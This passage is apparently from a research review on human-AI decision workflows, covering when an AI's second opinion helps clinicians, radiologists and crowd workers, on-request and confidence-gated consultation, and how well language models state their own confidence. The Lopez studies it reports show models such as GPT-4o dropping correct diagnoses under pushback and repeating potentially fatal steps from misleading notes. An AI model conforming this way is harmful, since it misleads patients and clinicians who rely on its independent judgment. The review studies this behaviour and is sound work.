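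The two trials probably had different results because the quality of the advice differed. Half of the advice in Yan's trial was deliberately wrong, while the AI in Everett and colleagues' trial scored well above the unaided physicians. Deferring to that AI usually helped, so physicians had less to gain from answering on their own first. Everett and colleagues' trial is therefore weak evidence that seeing the AI's answer first is safe, since it did not plant errors and can't show how each group would have handled them.

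Patients may also care about the order. In the vignette experiments in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the physician looked at its output only after making an independent assessment.

### When the person sways the AI

Another possible reason why the AI-second group did no better in Everett and colleagues' trial is that the AI had seen the physicians' answers. The researchers had explicitly instructed it to disregard them. Yet in a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI listed all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it went second, compared with 3% when it went first. Physicians in the AI-second group formed their judgement before seeing the AI's opinion, but that opinion often repeated their own diagnoses.

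In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in 21 configurations of eight language models, using 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first listed possible diagnoses from the case alone. It then received the same case with a clinician's notes and an instruction to do its own analysis. Some notes came with an expert's list of diagnoses that included the correct one, while others came with a misleading list that left it out.

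With the expert's notes, the share of runs in which the AI listed the correct diagnosis rose by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Misleading notes lowered it by an average of 5.4 points, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 configurations.

These averages are the wrong way to judge a second opinion, which is most valuable when the clinician has missed the diagnosis. In those cases, sharing the notes made the AI less likely to find it. The clinician's input looks helpful on average, but Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 20.4 points is probably copying, and an AI adds little by repeating a correct diagnosis already on the clinician's list.

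Misleading notes lowered GPT-4o's score by 29.8 points but barely changed Gemini 3 Pro's. The notes also proposed next steps that could harm the patient. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, while Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting repeated 11%. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the newer models were mostly less affected, so the averages may overstate the problem for current systems. The clinicians were also simulated, and real ones might write less one-sided notes.

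Misleading notes reduced GPT-5's rate of listing the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. One remedy was to add a sentence saying that the clinician was not confident in their reasoning. This closed the gap without losing the benefit of expert notes, but it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous next steps.

A more dependable remedy is to withhold the clinician's answer until the AI has given its own. Lopez and colleagues recommend this for models that conform easily. But if the clinician reads the AI's answer immediately, the clinician may anchor on it. Software could avoid both problems by giving the AI only the case and hiding its answer until the clinician has recorded one.

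### Telling the reader who gave the first opinion

When a workflow shows one reader's opinion to the next, the policy must settle whether the second reader should know if the first was a person or an AI. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested this on mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists each reviewed all 220 women's mammograms as second readers. For each review, the researchers randomised whether the first reader was an AI or one of five other radiologists, and whether the second reader was told which. Boxes showed the areas the first reader had marked as suspicious, and looked the same whether that reader was a person or an AI. The second reader could accept them, dismiss them or add more.

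Disclosing the first reader's identity raised corrections from 60 of 440 reviews (13.6%) to 84 of 440 (19.1%), counting AI and human first readers together. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that reading came from the AI. Sossavi and colleagues attribute this mainly to second readers removing the AI's false alarms.

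Even so, final decisions were less accurate when the AI went first.

| | AI read first | Radiologist read first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first reading | 74.0% | 84.5% |
| Accuracy of final decision | 80.8% | 85.0% |
| Sensitivity, first reading to final decision | 83.6% to 85.2% | 84.3% to 90.7% |
| Specificity, first reading to final decision | 71.5% to 79.5% | 84.5% to 83.6% |

Both results can hold because the AI made many more mistakes than the radiologists before the second reading. On these figures, the AI misjudged about 26 of every 100 breasts and the radiologists about 15.5. Second readers reduced the AI's errors to about 19 and the radiologists' to 15. To bring the AI's errors down to 15 as well, they would have had to remove 11 of the 26, or 42%, but they removed about 7, or 26%. These are net figures, because second readers also introduced some errors.

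The AI's specificity was low partly because the researchers had set its threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity. A stricter threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but risked missing more cancers. The twofold odds are therefore evidence of how second readers behaved, but not evidence that putting an AI first is a good policy.

Closer scrutiny also led to mistakes. In 13 reviews, second readers dismissed a cancer that the AI had correctly marked, though they never dismissed one that a human first reader had correctly marked. Seven of the dismissals happened with disclosure and six without, so disclosure was probably not the cause. Second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about benign masses.

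Disclosure probably helped because the second readers could use the information. Before starting, they had reviewed ten practice cases and read a one-page summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes. An "AI" label may be much less useful to someone who knows nothing about the system. The effect could also be smaller in real screening, where cancer is far rarer and radiologists can usually compare a mammogram with earlier ones. Because second readers always saw the first reader's marks, the study could not test whether they would have done better by reading independently.

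### Showing agreement and disagreement inside the AI

An AI that uses several kinds of data can show people whether each kind leads to the same verdict. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. All of them saw an AI's overall verdict, based on both photographs and technical specifications. Half also saw the AI's separate verdicts from the photographs alone and the specifications alone. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the separate verdicts agreed.

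| Partial verdicts | Measure | Hidden | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Followed the AI when it was right | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Agree | Rejected the AI when it was wrong | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Conflict | Followed the AI when it was right | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Conflict | Rejected the AI when it was wrong | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Seeing the partial verdicts agree made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. On the cars where the verdicts agreed, over-reliance rose from 62.5% to 75%. Overall accuracy on these cars still rose by 3.8 points because the AI was right three times out of four, but the display didn't help people recognise its mistakes. The partial verdicts came from the same underlying model, so they can share errors, which makes their agreement weaker confirmation than it appears.

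Showing participants the conflict between partial verdicts changed almost nothing. Mishra and colleagues argue that the conflict contained useful information that participants ignored. Across all conditions, participants rejected wrong advice 46.5% of the time when the partial verdicts conflicted and 31.2% of the time when they agreed. The difference was in the same direction even when the conflict was hidden, which suggests that errors were easier to spot in cases with conflict. This evidence is thin because it rests on only eight wrong verdicts of each kind. The AI was equally accurate whether or not the partial verdicts conflicted, so conflict was not a sign that its advice was more likely to be wrong.

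A deployed system might be different if its errors do cluster where its partial verdicts conflict. The display would then be more useful if it showed how often the AI is wrong in such cases, since people in this experiment had no way to know what a conflict meant. Mishra and colleagues also suggest showing the partial verdicts only when they conflict, so that agreement doesn't falsely reassure people.

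### Reasons, discussion and assigned dissent

In two experiments, giving reasons for an opinion mainly helped people accept correct advice, rather than reject wrong advice. In the used-car experiment, written explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be chance. Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment had a similar result. This is useful when the AI is more accurate than the person, but the benefit comes from persuasion more than from better checking. Explanations shown first may also strengthen anchoring, so it seems sensible to show them after the person has answered.

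The reasons given for an opinion may also affect whether people are willing to hear it. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, offered 121 participants three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for family. The most popular adviser, with 40% of choices, argued from the participant's own values but recommended the opposite of what those values would favour. People may welcome disagreement when it is argued from their own values. The study measured only which adviser people preferred, on questions with no right answer, so it can't show that such advisers improve decisions.

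The person and the AI can also respond to each other's opinions. Everett and colleagues' system compared the physician's diagnoses with the AI's, criticised each one and invited the physician to continue the conversation. An earlier trial with the same cases had found no significant benefit from an unmodified language model. Physicians working without AI scored about the same in both trials, so the difference in results suggests that the structured comparison helped. But these were separate trials, and 32% of participants in the earlier one had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in Everett and colleagues' trial. Both groups in the later trial had the structured comparison, so its own effect remains unknown.

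Free discussion may have contributed little. In the group that answered first, 14 of 43 physicians wrote nothing to the AI beyond the required input, but all 14 changed an answer after reading its analysis. Across the whole group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps improved in 36% of cases and worsened in 8%. Mishra and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people and an AI discussed their differences on each aspect of a decision. People relied on the AI more appropriately than they did with ordinary explanations, which suggests that focusing discussion on specific disagreements may help.

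Discussing a case with an AI is useful only if the AI changes its answer for good reasons. Lopez and colleagues had simulated clinicians argue for either the correct diagnosis or a plausible wrong one. GPT-4o switched to the clinician's diagnosis every time when it was wrong and the clinician was right, but it also switched 97% of the time when it was right and the clinician was wrong. Its eventual agreement was therefore almost no evidence that the clinician was right. The versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering switched about 27% of the time when they were wrong and 6% to 7% of the time when they were right. Their agreement was much more informative, but they kept most of their wrong diagnoses.

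The effect of the clinician's reasoning was also hard to predict. Adding a rationale to a wrong argument raised the rate at which GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned a correct diagnosis from 16.5% to 45.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in less often when the clinician gave reasons (42.9%) than when the clinician made a bare assertion (73.9%). A hospital therefore can't assume that a way of arguing that is safe with one model will be safe with another.

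A more confrontational option is to assign a second AI to argue against the primary AI's recommendation. The studies that Mishra and colleagues review give only indirect support for this. In one, by Lu and colleagues, a disagreeing second opinion reduced reliance whether or not the primary AI was right. In work on panels of AIs, a dissenting adviser sometimes led to better decisions. Neither finding concerns an adviser assigned to disagree every time. Such an adviser objects even when the recommendation is right, so its disagreement alone doesn't indicate a mistake. It can help only if its arguments are more convincing when the recommendation is wrong.

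In the 10,000-case example, if an assigned objector talked the person out of a quarter of the 612 good switches and a quarter of the 160 bad ones, 153 correct answers would be lost and 40 saved. To break even, the objector's success rate against the AI's wrong answers would have to be 3.8 times its success rate against the right ones.

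## Should a second opinion come with every case or only on request?

A second adviser usually gives an honest view of the case rather than objecting every time. In three experiments with paid online workers, Lu and colleagues tested showing that view with every case and showing it only on request. They preregistered all three, committing to their main measures and analyses before collecting the data.

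### A second opinion on every film review

Participants in all three experiments judged whether the same 20 film reviews were positive or negative. Each review was just under 300 words long, and the reviewer's star rating determined the correct answer. The AI's verdict appeared next to the review from the start and was right for 15 of the 20 reviews. Lu and colleagues deliberately chose not to train a very accurate AI because they needed enough mistakes to study over-reliance.

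To collect second opinions, the researchers had 34 other workers judge the reviews without seeing the AI's verdicts. They were right 64% of the time on average. The researchers then picked the three who agreed with the AI most often, three who agreed about half the time and the three who agreed least. In the first experiment, they randomly assigned 428 participants to four groups. One group saw only the AI's verdict. The other three also saw a peer's verdict on every review, without reasons, with each group's verdicts drawn at random from one of the three sets.

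Lu and colleagues report how often each set of peers agreed with the AI when it was right and when it was wrong. On a yes-or-no question, those rates also give the peers' accuracy.

| Peers | Agreed with the AI | Peers' own accuracy | Disagreements per 20 reviews | Disagreements in which the peer was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 77% | 72% | 4.7 | 43% |
| Medium agreement | 50% | 52% | 10.0 | 27% |
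| Low agreement | 30% | 42% | 14.0 | 26% |

Even the high-agreement peers were wrong in more than half of their disagreements with the AI, and the low-agreement peers were less accurate than random guessing. The groups therefore differed both in how accurate the second opinions were and in how often they conflicted with the AI, and the experiment can't show how much each difference mattered.

Second opinions of every kind reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance, and both effects tended to be larger when the peers disagreed with the AI more often. With high-agreement peers, over-reliance fell by 11.97 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6.10. (The paper reports these changes as percentages, but they match its effect sizes only as percentage points.) Accuracy did not change significantly in any group. Participants who saw medium- or low-agreement peers also spent longer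 on each review. Those who saw low-agreement peers became more confident in their correct answers, but their confidence in wrong answers did not change significantly.

### Does it matter whether the adviser is a person or an AI?

The second experiment, with 516 participants, tested whether the effect depended on who supposedly gave the second opinion. Some participants read that it came from another worker, and others that it came from a second AI trained with a different algorithm. In fact, all the second opinions came from the same human workers as before.

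The stated source did not significantly affect reliance or accuracy. Compared with people who saw only the AI's verdict, all four groups with second opinions under-relied on the AI more, and three over-relied on it less. Two of the four were significantly less accurate, so the results were slightly worse than in the first experiment.

This experiment tested the effect of the label on the second opinion. A real second AI might share more of the primary AI's mistakes than a crowd worker does, and so catch fewer of them. Lu and colleagues suggest that an AI could stand in for a human peer when nobody is available. Their experiment supports this only in that people would probably respond to the AI's opinion in much the same way.

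Adding material to every case may also change very little. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), participants predicted people's incomes and reoffending with an AI's help, and some also saw a language model's analysis. The analysis made no significant difference to accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance, whether participants saw it in stages or all at once. However, an analysis may give people less reason to depart from the AI's recommendation than a second verdict would.

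### Why accuracy did not improve

Lu and colleagues looked at individual reviews to find out why decisions had not improved when over-reliance fell. They estimated how a peer's agreement or disagreement changed the odds that a participant would follow the AI, compared with seeing no second opinion.

When a high-agreement peer disagreed with the AI, participants' odds of following the AI fell by about 70% if the AI was right and 68% if it was wrong. For a typical participant and review, the chance of following a correct AI verdict dropped from about 87% to 67%, and the chance of following a wrong one from about 79% to 55%. Participants took the peer's objections seriously but could barely tell good ones from bad ones. Over 20 reviews, high-agreement peers raised about 2.7 mistaken objections and 2 correct ones, so the harm and the benefit largely cancelled out.

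In the first experiment, a peer's agreement with the AI never significantly increased reliance on it. When the AI was wrong and the peer agreed with it, participants followed the AI somewhat less often than people who saw no second opinion. Lu and colleagues suggest that people may use the overall rate of agreement as a rough guide to the AI's quality. After several disagreements, they would then become warier of the AI in general, without working out which of its verdicts are wrong. The second experiment fits this explanation, because people there also followed the AI's correct verdicts less often, even when the second opinion agreed.

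The same problem can arise with more than two advisers. Tsuchiya and Baba found that disagreement within a panel of three AIs made people less willing to follow the majority, without reliably making them more accurate.

On yes-or-no questions, overrides improve accuracy only when more than half of them are correct. The same is true of a second adviser's objections if they are equally likely to move people away from the AI whether it is right or wrong. More than half of the objections are correct only when the second adviser is more accurate overall than the AI. This holds even when the two tend to make the same errors, because a case that both get wrong lowers both of their scores equally.

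None of the three sets of peers was more accurate than the AI. Less accurate peers could still have helped if participants had recognised which objections were sound, but a verdict alone gave them little basis for judging that.

### How accurate can the AI be before second opinions do harm?

Lu and colleagues point out that over-reliance fell by more than under-reliance rose, and that the effect on accuracy should therefore depend on how good the AI is. A fall in over-reliance helps only when the AI is wrong, and a rise in under-reliance hurts only when it is right. If the AI is right on a share *a* of cases and the changes stay the same size as with high-agreement peers, then

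change in accuracy, in percentage points = 11.97 × (1 − a) − 6.10 × a

| AI's accuracy | Gain from less over-reliance | Loss from more under-reliance | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.0 | 3.1 | +2.9 |
| 66% | 4.1 | 4.0 | about 0 |
| 75% | 3.0 | 4.6 | −1.6 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 5.5 | −4.3 |
| 95% | 0.6 | 5.8 | −5.2 |

A second opinion on every case would make people less accurate if the AI's accuracy is above 11.97 / (11.97 + 6.10), or about 66%. The AI in the experiment was 75% accurate, which gives an expected loss of 1.6 points, small enough to explain why the researchers found no significant change. With a 95% accurate AI, the second opinion would lower people's accuracy by more than 5 points, because it would mostly lead them to reject correct advice.

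The exact break-even point is uncertain. If under-reliance had risen by 4 points instead of 6, the break-even point would be about 75%, still well below the accuracy most organisations would want from an AI they use.

An organisation might accept lower accuracy if following a wrong recommendation did much more harm than rejecting a right one. Lu and colleagues say that second opinions on every case could be worthwhile where the priority is to avoid over-reliance, as in high-stakes decisions. For this to be worthwhile on these figures, following a wrong recommendation would have to do about 1.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one if the AI were 75% accurate, and almost 10 times as much if it were 95% accurate.

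### A second opinion only on request

If second opinions do harm mainly when the AI is right, one solution is to show them only when people suspect it is wrong. The third experiment had 336 participants in three groups. Two groups could click a button to see a peer's verdict, with high-agreement peers for one group and low-agreement peers for the other. The third group had no button.

Most people who could request a second opinion never did. In the high-agreement group, 31 participants (34%) asked for one at least once, as did 44 (39%) in the low-agreement group. Those who asked did so often, on about 48% of reviews in the high-agreement group and 39% in the low-agreement group. Averaged over everyone who had the option, second opinions were seen on about 15% of reviews.

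The fairest test of the policy compares everyone who had the button with everyone who did not, because the researchers assigned people to these groups at random. In this comparison, having the button increased under-reliance and did not significantly change over-reliance or accuracy. For high-agreement peers, under-reliance rose nearly as much as in the first experiment (a standardised effect of 0.12 against 0.14), although people saw far fewer second opinions. Unlike showing an opinion every time, offering the button did not slow people down.

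The results were more encouraging for people who actually asked for a second opinion. In an exploratory analysis, Lu and colleagues matched the 31 askers in the high-agreement group with people in the no-button group who were similar in age, education, programming knowledge and other characteristics. Over-reliance was 47% among the askers and 61% among their matches. Under-reliance was not significantly higher among the askers, and the reported accuracy figures imply it was about 20% in both groups. The askers were right on 73% of reviews and their matches on 69%, a difference that could be due to chance.

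Basing a policy on this result would be risky. People who ask for a second opinion may already be more careful or more doubtful of the AI than people who don't, and matching them on demographics can't remove that difference. Nobody knows which members of the no-button group would have asked if they could. The benefit also depended on the peers. Among the 44 people who asked low-agreement peers, over-reliance fell but under-reliance rose.

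The exploratory result is also hard to reconcile with the randomised one. If asking a high-agreement peer did not increase under-reliance, the increase across the whole group must have come from people who never asked. The button may have made them doubt the AI, but it seems at least as likely that 31 pairs were too few to show an increase among people who asked.

Lu and colleagues suggest that asking for second opinions worked because people asked more often when the AI was wrong. In the high-agreement group, askers requested a second opinion on 50.6% of the reviews the AI got wrong and 46.5% of those it got right. In the low-agreement group, the rates were 43.1% and 37.5%. Across both groups, the difference was very small and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.086). The average asker in the high-agreement group made about 9.5 requests, including 2.5 on the AI's five mistakes. Choosing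 the same number of reviews at random would have covered 2.4 of those mistakes.

### Are people more careful with advice they asked for?

Another argument for waiting until people ask is that they may think harder about advice they have chosen to see. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) gives little support to this argument. The researchers asked people six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI almost always got wrong.

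In one experiment, 843 participants either had no AI or could choose whether to consult one on each question. In another, with 853 participants, the AI's answer appeared automatically. Some participants in both experiments earned ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, while others had nothing at stake.

| | AI on request | AI shown automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, nothing at stake | 11% | 7% |
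| Right answers, money at stake | 16% | 14% |
| Declined to answer, nothing at stake | 2% | 1% |
| Declined to answer, money at stake | 8% | 7% |

Without AI, people in both experiments were right on 27% to 28% of questions and declined to answer 32% to 41% of them. Access to wrong advice therefore did about as much harm when people had to request it as when it appeared automatically. Marcoccia and colleagues recruited the two samples separately, so small differences between the columns mean little.

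The results were probably similar mainly because people asked for advice almost every time. With no money at stake, they requested it on an average of 5.27 of the six questions. With money at stake, they requested it on 4.53, and their accuracy rose. Giving advice only on request can't protect people much if they nearly always request it. However, this experiment concerned a first opinion, and Lu and colleagues' participants were far less eager to request a second one. Marcoccia and colleagues also note that they have not tested whether people are as quick to stop saying "I don't know" when the AI is usually right.

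### Who asks for advice?

Under an on-request policy, who gets a second opinion depends on people's habits and self-confidence, which may have little to do with who needs help. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), 200 Americans planned four events, including a camping trip and a staff retreat. They could click to see a plan from ChatGPT, and did so for 81% of events. 126 participants asked every time, and 16 never asked.

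People asked for advice more often when they had less confidence in themselves and more in the AI. That would be sensible if their confidence matched their ability, but it seems to have matched poorly. Among people who took the advice, those who felt more confident in their own planning produced slightly less complete plans.

Colombatto and colleagues had also removed an important step from each AI plan. People included that step in 15% of the plans they wrote after asking for advice, compared with 30% of those they wrote without it. But the plans written with advice covered about 55% of the steps in a model answer, while the others covered 27%. People chose whether to ask, so the advice may not have caused all of either difference. Still, we would expect this pattern if people accepted a useful plan without checking what it had left out.

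Habit mattered even more when people could check an answer they already had. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 participants answered six factual questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer. The chatbot was right half the time. Participants could question it further, search the web or consult another AI, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

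Eighty-two people consulted a source other than an AI for all six questions, 63 never did, and only 54 did for some questions but not others. People who trusted chatbots more checked less. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked its answer.

Participants did search more often when they thought a question would be hard for the chatbot, but their impressions of difficulty were unreliable. Thinking a question was hard for the chatbot made them more likely to reject its answer, whether it was right or wrong.

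Yazan and colleagues found that people who visited more AI sources were more accurate, while visiting more ordinary websites made no difference. When the researchers analysed the chatbot's right and wrong answers separately, the association was significant only for the right ones. The second AI may mainly have reassured people about correct answers rather than helped them spot mistakes. People also chose whether to consult it, so the study can't show that consulting it made them more accurate.

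### Clinicians with an AI button

Penda Health, a chain of 16 outpatient clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, provides evidence on requests for second opinions by professionals treating real patients. Its clinics are staffed largely by clinical officers, who have degrees but are not medical doctors. After making their own judgment, clinicians could press a button in the record system to send their notes from a visit to GPT-4 and get comments on the diagnosis, tests or treatment as a second opinion.

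Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that clinicians used the button in 21.7% of 258,106 visits over eight months in 2024. Use rose from 4% to 47% over the period, as the company encouraged adoption and clinicians became more confident in the tool. The effect of an on-request policy can therefore change a lot over time, even if the rule stays the same.

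In interviews, clinicians described using the AI for difficult or unclear cases and skipping it when a case looked familiar. This is a reasonable way to save time, but it means they won't consult the AI on a case that only looks familiar. Obong'o and colleagues warn that overconfidence may lead clinicians to use such a tool too little, and recommend considering designs that do not depend on clinicians asking.

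The clinicians rated 31% of the AI's responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. But satisfaction is weak evidence of accuracy, especially when people choose which responses to rate. The records also didn't show how often clinicians made mistakes on visits where they hadn't asked the AI for advice. Without that number, we can't know whether they asked about the right cases.

### What happens when asking costs something?

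An organisation can discourage unnecessary requests by charging for them or making them take more effort. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) tested this with logic puzzles. Participants had to put six objects in the right order, and some could ask an AI to reveal one object's position. The AI was always right, but nobody told the participants this.

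Each solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents. People made an average of 6.67 requests in 20 minutes when each request cost 0.1 points, and 3.33 when it cost 0.18 points. A price difference of 1.2 cents may therefore have halved requests for advice. The evidence is weak, because the groups had only 43 and 39 people and the difference passed only a lenient statistical test (one-sided p < 0.10). About 40% of the people who could ask for advice never did.

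Charging for a second opinion makes people request it less often, but does not necessarily make them better at choosing when to ask. The AI in this experiment was the only adviser and never made a mistake, so the experiment could not test whether people who pay for a second opinion request it on the cases that the primary AI gets wrong. A high price could also deter people from asking when they need to.

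After the AI was removed, participants who had used it solved puzzles more slowly on average than those who had not, placing 3.42 objects correctly per minute compared with 3.86. Wu and colleagues found that improvement was linked to the share of time people spent working alone before asking for help, not to the number of requests. This is a correlation, but it suggests that asking people who are still learning to try first might preserve more learning than limiting how often they can get help.

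The effort of using a second opinion can matter as much as its price. The Kenyan clinics introduced a one-paragraph version of the AI's advice after clinicians complained that the original was too long for a busy practice. Over the whole period, 61% of requests were for the short version and 15% for the detailed one. In Lu and colleagues' third experiment, getting a second opinion took only a click and a few seconds of reading, yet most participants still didn't request one.

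### Do the results apply to stronger AIs?

Lu and colleagues (2024) deliberately used a weak AI, so their experiments can't show how people would treat second opinions if the primary AI were right on 95% of cases. People who knew it was that accurate might ignore a peer's objections, and the losses in the break-even table would then be too large.

The losses could also be larger than in the table. If the AI improved to 95% but the high-agreement peers stayed at 72%, the peers would be wrong on 28% of cases and the AI on only 5%. The peers would then object to correct advice on at least 23% of cases, compared with 13% in the experiment. As AIs improve, an ordinary colleague's opinion on every case becomes more likely to do harm, unless the colleague is especially good at the cases the AI gets wrong.

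A second AI could improve along with the primary one. If two AIs were each right on 95% of cases and made independent errors, they would disagree on 9.5% of cases, and each would be right in half of those. Showing both answers would do little harm, but it would help only if the person could tell which one was right. The experiments with newer chatbots are discouraging, since people in Yazan and colleagues' study checked wrong answers no more often than right ones.

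The participants may be a bigger limitation than the AI. The median person finished the first experiment in 176 seconds. Twenty reviews of almost 300 words would take more than 20 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so most people can only have skimmed them. Lu and colleagues argue that this resembles commercial data labelling, where workers also hurry. Such hurried work is much less like a doctor considering a diagnosis. A doctor also usually knows the colleague giving the second opinion and can ask for reasons, which might make a sound objection easier to recognise.

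When the AI is accurate, the evidence favours offering a second opinion on request over showing a weaker adviser's opinion on every case, mainly because people see fewer unhelpful objections. However, no experiment here randomly assigned people to one policy or the other. Asking about the right cases also becomes harder as the AI's mistakes become rarer. If the AI were right 95% of the time and people asked at the same rates as in Lu and colleagues' high-agreement group, only about one request in 18 would concern a mistake.

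## Can the system decide when a second opinion is needed?

When a second opinion comes only on request, the decision-maker has to suspect a mistake first, but in the experiments people requested one for the AI's wrong answers hardly more often than for its right ones. With confidence gating, the system decides instead, but this works only as well as its estimate of confidence or risk and the threshold that triggers a consultation.

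### Where to put the threshold

Whether a consultation is worthwhile on a particular case depends on four numbers:

- c is the chance that the current answer is right.
- r is the chance that a consultation rescues the answer if it is wrong.
- i is the chance that a consultation spoils the answer if it is right.
- k is the cost of a consultation, as a share of the loss from an error.

Without a consultation, the answer is right with probability c. With one, it is right with probability c(1 − i) + (1 − c)r, which adds the right answers that survive to the wrong ones that the adviser corrects. The consultation pays if the improvement exceeds the cost:

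(1 − c) × r − c × i > k

Solving for c gives the rule:

consult when c < (r − k) / (r + i)

Suppose a consultation corrects 40% of wrong answers and changes 5% of right answers to wrong ones, and one error is as bad as having to make 50 consultations, so k is 0.02. The threshold is then 0.38 / 0.45, or about 84%.

| Chance the answer is right | Errors corrected per 100 cases | Right answers spoiled | Cost, in errors | Net gain |
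|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16 | 3 | 2 | +11 |
| 80% | 8 | 4 | 2 | +2 |
| 90% | 4 | 4.5 | 2 | −2.5 |
| 95% | 2 | 4.75 | 2 | −4.75 |

At 90%, consulting would do harm even if it were free, because it spoils more answers than it corrects.

Rules like this have a long history in medicine. Pauker and Kassirer published "The threshold approach to clinical decision making" in 1980, and recent work on AI-assisted decisions, such as *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026), still cites it.

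The rule also explains why a gate might use risk instead of confidence. When an error would be very harmful, the burden of a consultation is small by comparison, so k shrinks and the threshold rises. In this example, the threshold is 89% when k is zero and 44% when the burden of a consultation is a fifth of the harm from an error. If k is as large as r, consulting is never worthwhile.

The hardest number to estimate is r. The high-agreement peers in Lu and colleagues' film-review experiment correspond roughly to an r of 0.12 and an i of 0.061, so even a free consultation would help only below about 66%, the break-even point worked out earlier. Correlated errors make consultation less useful, since the second adviser may also get wrong the cases on which an AI is least sure. If r is close to zero on the hardest cases, the system should either not seek a second opinion on them or send them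 to a better adviser, and consult the ordinary one on cases of medium difficulty.

### What overconfidence does to the gate

The AI in the 10,000-case example is right 90% of the time. Suppose it is right on 96% of the 8,000 easier cases and 66% of the 2,000 harder ones, and that r and i are the same as before.

| Policy | Consultations | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Final right answers |
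|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never consult | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9,000 |
| Consult on every case | 10,000 | 400 | 450 | 8,950 |
| Consult below 84% | 2,000 | 272 | 66 | 9,206 |

With accurate confidence, the gate beats both of the simpler policies while consulting on only a fifth of the cases. But if the AI is overconfident and reports 99% on the easier cases and 90% on the harder ones, no case falls below the 84% threshold. The system then never consults anyone and loses the 206 extra right answers. To an outside observer, the lack of consultations would look like a sign that the AI was doing well.

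This kind of overconfidence can be corrected because the AI still reports lower confidence on harder cases. Anyone who compared its past reports with the correct answers would find that it was right 66% of the time when it reported 90%, and could move the gate to a reported 95%. If the AI reported 95% on every case, no threshold would help. So a gate needs confidence estimates that rank cases in roughly the right order, and enough past cases with known answers to convert that ranking into probabilities.

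### Whose confidence should it be?

If the current answer is the AI's, the obvious estimate to use is the AI's confidence. If the answer is a person's, the person can report how sure they are. Relying on this report is similar to the on-request policy and has the same main weakness. People do not ask for help with mistakes they feel sure about.

A separate model can also estimate the chance of an error, whoever made the decision. It might learn from past cases or check the work. It can also estimate whether the second adviser would do any better, which neither the AI's nor the person's confidence measures.

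### Is a language model's stated confidence good enough?

The easiest way to obtain a language model's confidence is to ask for it. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, did this with open research problems in mathematics. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked 100 conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, stated a probability for each, and then tried to prove or disprove them. The researchers excluded 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. On the remaining 87, the model had given itself an average 61.7% chance of success, but it succeeded on only 10.3%.

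| Stated chance | Problems | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 38% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0% |

These probabilities would be a very poor basis for decisions if taken literally, but they rank the problems usefully. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher stated chance than a randomly chosen unsolved one 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Someone with a limited budget could have attempted only the 17 problems rated 75% or higher and solved four of them, a success rate of 24%, compared with 7% for the rest.

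The ranking figure is rough because it rests on nine successes. The test was also harder than the task most gates would face. The model had to forecast its success before starting work, while a gate usually has an answer to assess. In addition, the test used only problems with high forecasts, which tends to select those where the forecast is too high.

In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues asked 15 models for an answer and a probability on 200 multiple-choice questions. They scored the models with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and whether the answer was right (1) or wrong (0). Lower is better, so an answer given at 90% scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five of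 the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score expected from guessing at random and always reporting 25%.

The Brier score measures accuracy as well as calibration. The questions were deliberately strange (one was to give the fifth word of a *Harry Potter* chapter), and newer models have replaced many of those tested. The spread between models is still large enough to matter. The worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 despite being one of the newer ones, and nearly all its probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%.

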